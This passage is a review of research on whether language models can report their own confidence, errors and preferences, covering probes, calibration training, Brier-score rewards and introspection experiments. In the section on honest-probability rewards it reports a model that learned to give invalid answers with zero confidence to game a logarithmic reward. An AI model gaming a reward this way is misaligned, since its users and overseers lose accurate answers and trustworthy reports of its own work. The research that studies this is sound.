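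All four models relied heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare the numbers at different places in the solution. Changing the activations of a few of these heads could control the model's verdict. The comparison catches an error when the solution gives 13 as the sum but 16 in the conclusion, but misses it when 16 appears in both places, because the numbers match.

The order of the computation may explain why the models rely on this shortcut. They mostly judged the solution in their middle layers but computed the correct sum mainly in higher ones, too late to use it in the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from higher layers into lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

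These were very small models adding single digits, and larger ones probably check sums in other ways too. Still, the R1 models' reasoning about the eggs shows how a consistent mistake could go undetected. After the planted sum, each line followed from the one before, with six eggs used, ten left and $20 earned. In one trial, the researchers added "Wait" to the reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model wrote that it would double-check. It went through the same figures again, including the six, and confirmed $20. It didn't add three and four and get seven until the final answer.

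## What changes when models are trained to report on themselves

When a model's activations contain more information than its words, researchers can train it to report more of that information. If its reports improve, the model may have learned to put an internal signal into words, or it may only have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, which an outsider could learn from the same examples.

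### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten downloadable models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy. The models estimated how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right before answering it, with no written reasoning. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers compared the estimates with two quantities that they calculated from the probabilities the original model gave to the options:

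accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − (−Σ p · log p) ÷ log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts everything on one of them.

The training added a small set of weights to each model and a linear probe that turned its last activations into a number between 0 and 1. The trained confidence was therefore the probe's output rather than text the model wrote. The altered network could no longer answer the questions. On topics left out of training, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained probes. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of having the model state its confidence in words.

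The probes tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on medical questions, but the reverse was true on arithmetic. Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy on medical questions, compared with 0.84 and 0.99 on arithmetic. The ten models showed the same split on average, and results on science questions were similar to those on medical questions.

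The difference matters most when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose it puts 97 percent of its probability on one of four options and 1 percent on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right, so a model that reports its consistency would state 88 percent confidence in both cases. That is reasonable if the favoured option is right, because the model's accuracy is then 0.97, but far too high if the option is wrong and the accuracy is 0.01. Qwen3.5-9B's probe gave high confidence on many medical questions of this second kind. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy was near zero on many questions.

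Errors like this may be common. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each question from each model. All three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of the nine errors made by one model and two of the eight made by the other. Those numbers are too small to estimate a rate.

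Yax and colleagues attribute the split to how far the test questions were from the training questions. In arithmetic, the models trained on easy addition and harder multiplication, then were tested on easy multiplication. The other tests used separate subjects, such as philosophy or ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency too. Consistency tracking also appeared early in training. In science and medicine, accuracy tracking came later and only for the questions used in training.

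Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person because the model reads how concentrated its own beliefs are. They call accuracy tracking third-person because an observer could also learn from examples which topics a model is good at. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained everything, consistency tracking remained, but most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared. So the probe wasn't simply picking up the answer probabilities just before the model output them.

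However, knowledge of topics can't easily explain the arithmetic result. All the test questions were easy multiplications, so confidence based only on how well the model multiplies in general would be about the same for each. A correlation of 0.99 requires telling individual questions apart. Training on 108,000 arithmetic problems, with labels that depended on the correct option, may have taught the network to work out the answer itself and compare it with the option the original model favoured.

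The first-person reading also needs to be tested against a second model, which might predict from the question alone whether the first model's answers will be concentrated on one option. Training the second model on the same consistency scores would show whether the first predicts its own consistency any better.

### A pre-registered attempt to train the words

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence, which was almost always near the maximum. He registered his hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. He predicted that training would make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on new trivia questions.

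For each training question, he converted the number of right answers in ten attempts into a target, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. The target therefore reflects how often the model is right, which requires an answer key, rather than just how often its answers agree. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the plan included a filter that removed the 893 of 2,000 questions for which the model's most common answer was wrong.

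| Training | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Planned, with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Unplanned, without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The planned experiment failed, and the registered rules called for stopping. Cacioli traced the failure to the filter, which had removed nearly all the examples with low targets, so a model could do well in training by stating 95 percent every time.

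He then trained on all 2,000 questions, in what he calls an exploratory analysis that needs replication. This time the stated confidence improved substantially. Of the 1,000 test questions, the model stated 5 percent confidence on 494 and got 22 percent of them right, and it stated 95 percent on 498 and got 77 percent right. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but both confidence levels were too extreme, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. The AUROC of its stated confidence was still below the probe's 0.805 on the original model.

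As a control, Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, and the AUROC was 0.501. Training on the format was therefore not enough, and the gain depended on matching each question with its own success rate. But shuffling would also prevent a model from learning which questions are hard, so the control can't show whether the model uses a signal about its answer. Cacioli acknowledges that the model may instead recognise surface features of the questions it always fails. Giving the trained model different answers to the same question would help to distinguish these possibilities.

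The unplanned training also raised accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 54.2 to 77.4 percent. The increase probably doesn't reflect new knowledge, because the model's replies had become short and regular, and Cacioli had to use different programs to read the answers before and after training. The model trained on shuffled targets is a poor comparison because it gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

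### Self-checking without examples of it

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used similar targets but trained only the confidence score, leaving the reasoning and the answer free to change. Llama 3.2 3B solved school mathematics problems, and the target for each problem was the share of ten attempts that were right. After training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and its accuracy from 68.7 to 71.3 percent.

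After training, the model began to write words such as "recalculate" in the middle of its solutions, although the training examples included no instruction to check its work. Another model detected self-checking in 20 percent of the trained model's replies, up from under 1.5 percent before training. Low-confidence replies were longer and contained more checks. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence score, so training that improves the score can also change the reasoning.

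Part of the improvement in calibration did not come from self-knowledge. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21 before training, about 0.11 after training on random targets as a control, and 0.06 after training on the real targets. Two thirds of the gain therefore occurred with targets that contained no information about the particular problem. The longer replies, by contrast, mostly depended on real targets.

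Despite the paper's title, the stated confidence can't have triggered the checking, because the model writes it last. An internal sign of difficulty might cause both the checking and the low confidence. Or the model might lower its confidence because its written solution is long and hesitant, as an outside reader would. Jang and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by having another model rate the same solutions, as Podolak and Verma did with DeepSeek's reasoning.

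### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target for each question. The model answers, states its confidence, and receives a reward that depends on both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the following reward, where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (q − z)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

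p − [p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q²] = p² − (q − p)²

If a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The reward is therefore highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. With a 70 percent chance, it earns 0.49 on average by stating 70 percent and 0.40 by stating 100 percent. An honest model's average reward is p², which rises with its chance of being right, so it still gains by looking for better answers.

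Some rules that reward honest confidence don't also reward the model for giving its best answer. One alternative replaces the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. For any given answer, the model still scores best by stating its confidence honestly. But if its best answer has only a 30 percent chance of being right, the expected reward for giving that answer honestly is about −0.31. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1. In a small experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained with the logarithmic rule learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier rule got 34.4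 percent right, with an ECE of 0.02.

These rewards favour better confidence estimates, whatever the model bases them on. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90 percent of the easy ones right and 10 percent of the hard ones. It gets an average reward of 0.25 if it states 50 percent confidence every time, and 0.41 if it states 90 percent on easy questions and 10 percent on hard ones. The reward is the same whether the model recognises the hard questions from their wording or from an internal signal about its answer.

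### When a model hardly varies its confidence

Training with rewards can only reinforce replies that the model gives. In the usual method, the model answers a question several times, and training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average. If every reply says "95%", training can't reinforce a lower number, even if a lower number would have scored better.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this problem in three reasoning models, which stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. They analysed a simplified model that picks from a fixed list of numbers:

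push towards a number = its probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of being right, but states 95 percent confidence in 99 of 100 replies and 30 percent in the other. The push from training towards 30 percent is 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times larger. A number that the model never states gets no push, however good it would be.

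When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its expected calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

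Their remedy is a stage of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt each question 50 times and give every reply its own target:

target = ½ · (share of attempts that were right) + ½ · (1 if this reply is right, otherwise 0)

On a question with a 20 percent success rate, a right reply gets a target of 60 percent and a wrong one gets 10 percent. Training then uses equal numbers of replies for each target value, which keeps the low-confidence examples that Cacioli's filter removed. The model learns confidence scores from all the replies but reasoning only from the right ones. Adding this stage improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones with five reinforcement learning methods. Because the target differs between right and wrong replies to the same question, knowing the question's difficulty isn't enough to match it, though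 a reader who could follow the reasoning might be able to.

### Rewarding a judgement about the report

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to match their confidence to their own consistency. The main reward depended on whether the confidence in each sentence agreed with how consistently other sampled replies supported it. The model also had to predict what share of its sentences would pass this test. If a reply was better than average on the main reward, its advantage on that reward was multiplied by 1 + Z:

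Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the new method, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well confidence matched consistency. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. The paper's headline gain of up to 63 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B, whose score fell slightly with ordinary reinforcement learning.

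It is unclear how much the model's self-judgement contributed. If the model predicts that 90 percent of its sentences will pass and only 60 percent do, the multiplier is still 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. So the method nearly doubles the weight of good replies even when the self-judgement is far off. Using a constant multiplier of about 1.9 would show how much of the gain comes from this extra weight alone.

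Liu and colleagues trained on one set of trivia questions, and the improvement carried over to nine other sets, including mathematics. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that consistency tracking transfers to new subjects.

### Reporting what drives a choice

Training a model to state its confidence can't show whether it can explain its decisions. To test this, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character's choices depended on five features, such as ceiling height, with random weights from −100 to +100 so that nobody could guess the preferences. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

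The researchers then asked the models, in a new conversation, how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models could not have inferred the weights from their choices, because the conversation did not include any of those choices.

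Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. That gain is weaker evidence of access, because another model could also guess the preferences of a character like Jean Valjean.

Models might be able to report even random weights without introspection. A model trained to choose for Macbeth may learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and it can use this fact both to choose and to report the weights. Plunkett and colleagues did not test how the models produced their reports, and they note that training on the choices might have taught the models to report accurately as a side effect.

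### Whether the report and the choice share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with downloadable models so that they could examine the computation. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices, and it learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

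The delay seems to depend on where the model stores the preferences. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in all 40 layers never learned to report accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much better reports. The researchers suggest that the preferences have to be available early enough for later layers to put them into words.

They then compared the causes of choices and reports directly. They taught one new character at a time to the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, using a small set of added weights. They kept 32 pairs in which both versions chose well but only the late one reported accurately. For each version, they estimated how much every part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the late versions and 0.08 in the early ones.

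Because these estimates are approximate, Atkinson and colleagues also intervened by switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer pieces to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that these models' reports and choices have a common cause, and therefore that the reports are grounded.

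The similarity score can't yet identify a trustworthy model. Scores for accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model. Every accurate reporter was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the score might reflect some other difference between the versions. Comparing accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same version would help rule this out.

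### Explaining activations and hints

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than other models can. In one task, the researchers took a direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations and gave it, as if it were a word, to an explainer model, which had to describe the text that activates it. The table shows how well these descriptions matched reference labels, and how well descriptions of ordinary activations predicted where those activations would recur. Both scores are out of 100.

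| Explainer | Match with labels | Prediction for ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained itself better than Qwen or the model's much larger relative explained it. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model, explained it just as well, so the advantage comes from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu raised the same objection to comparisons between unlike models.

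In another task, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 58.1 percent. Before training, Qwen was right in 8.9 percent of cases and seldom said that the hint mattered, although the researchers had chosen questions so that it mattered in about half.

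Training can therefore correct omissions like those Eftekharizadeh found, where models left the expert's suggestion out of their explanations. The trained Qwen may work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two, which is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. That would give useful information about what caused an answer without requiring the model to observe the process directly. The training also changes only the explainer, so its reports describe the model as it was before training.

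### Translating activations from outside

In the task with activation directions, the explainer interprets a vector it is given more than it reports on its own processing. Researchers extract the vector, give it to a separate copy of the model and read the description. The explainer can even come from another model family, as Qwen's score of 70.3 shows. Some related tools, such as SelfIE, insert a vector into a model and have the model describe it without training it for the task. Others train one model to answer questions about another's activations.

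Unlike asking the model, translation can pick up a signal that never affects the model's words. The hidden signs of error described in the previous section are natural targets. But the translator is also a language model, and its fluent descriptions may contain guesses. The reference labels are uncertain too, because an automated method produced them and the trained Llama's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels did. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, shows only that the information is present. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recommends checking a model's descriptions of its internals with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.
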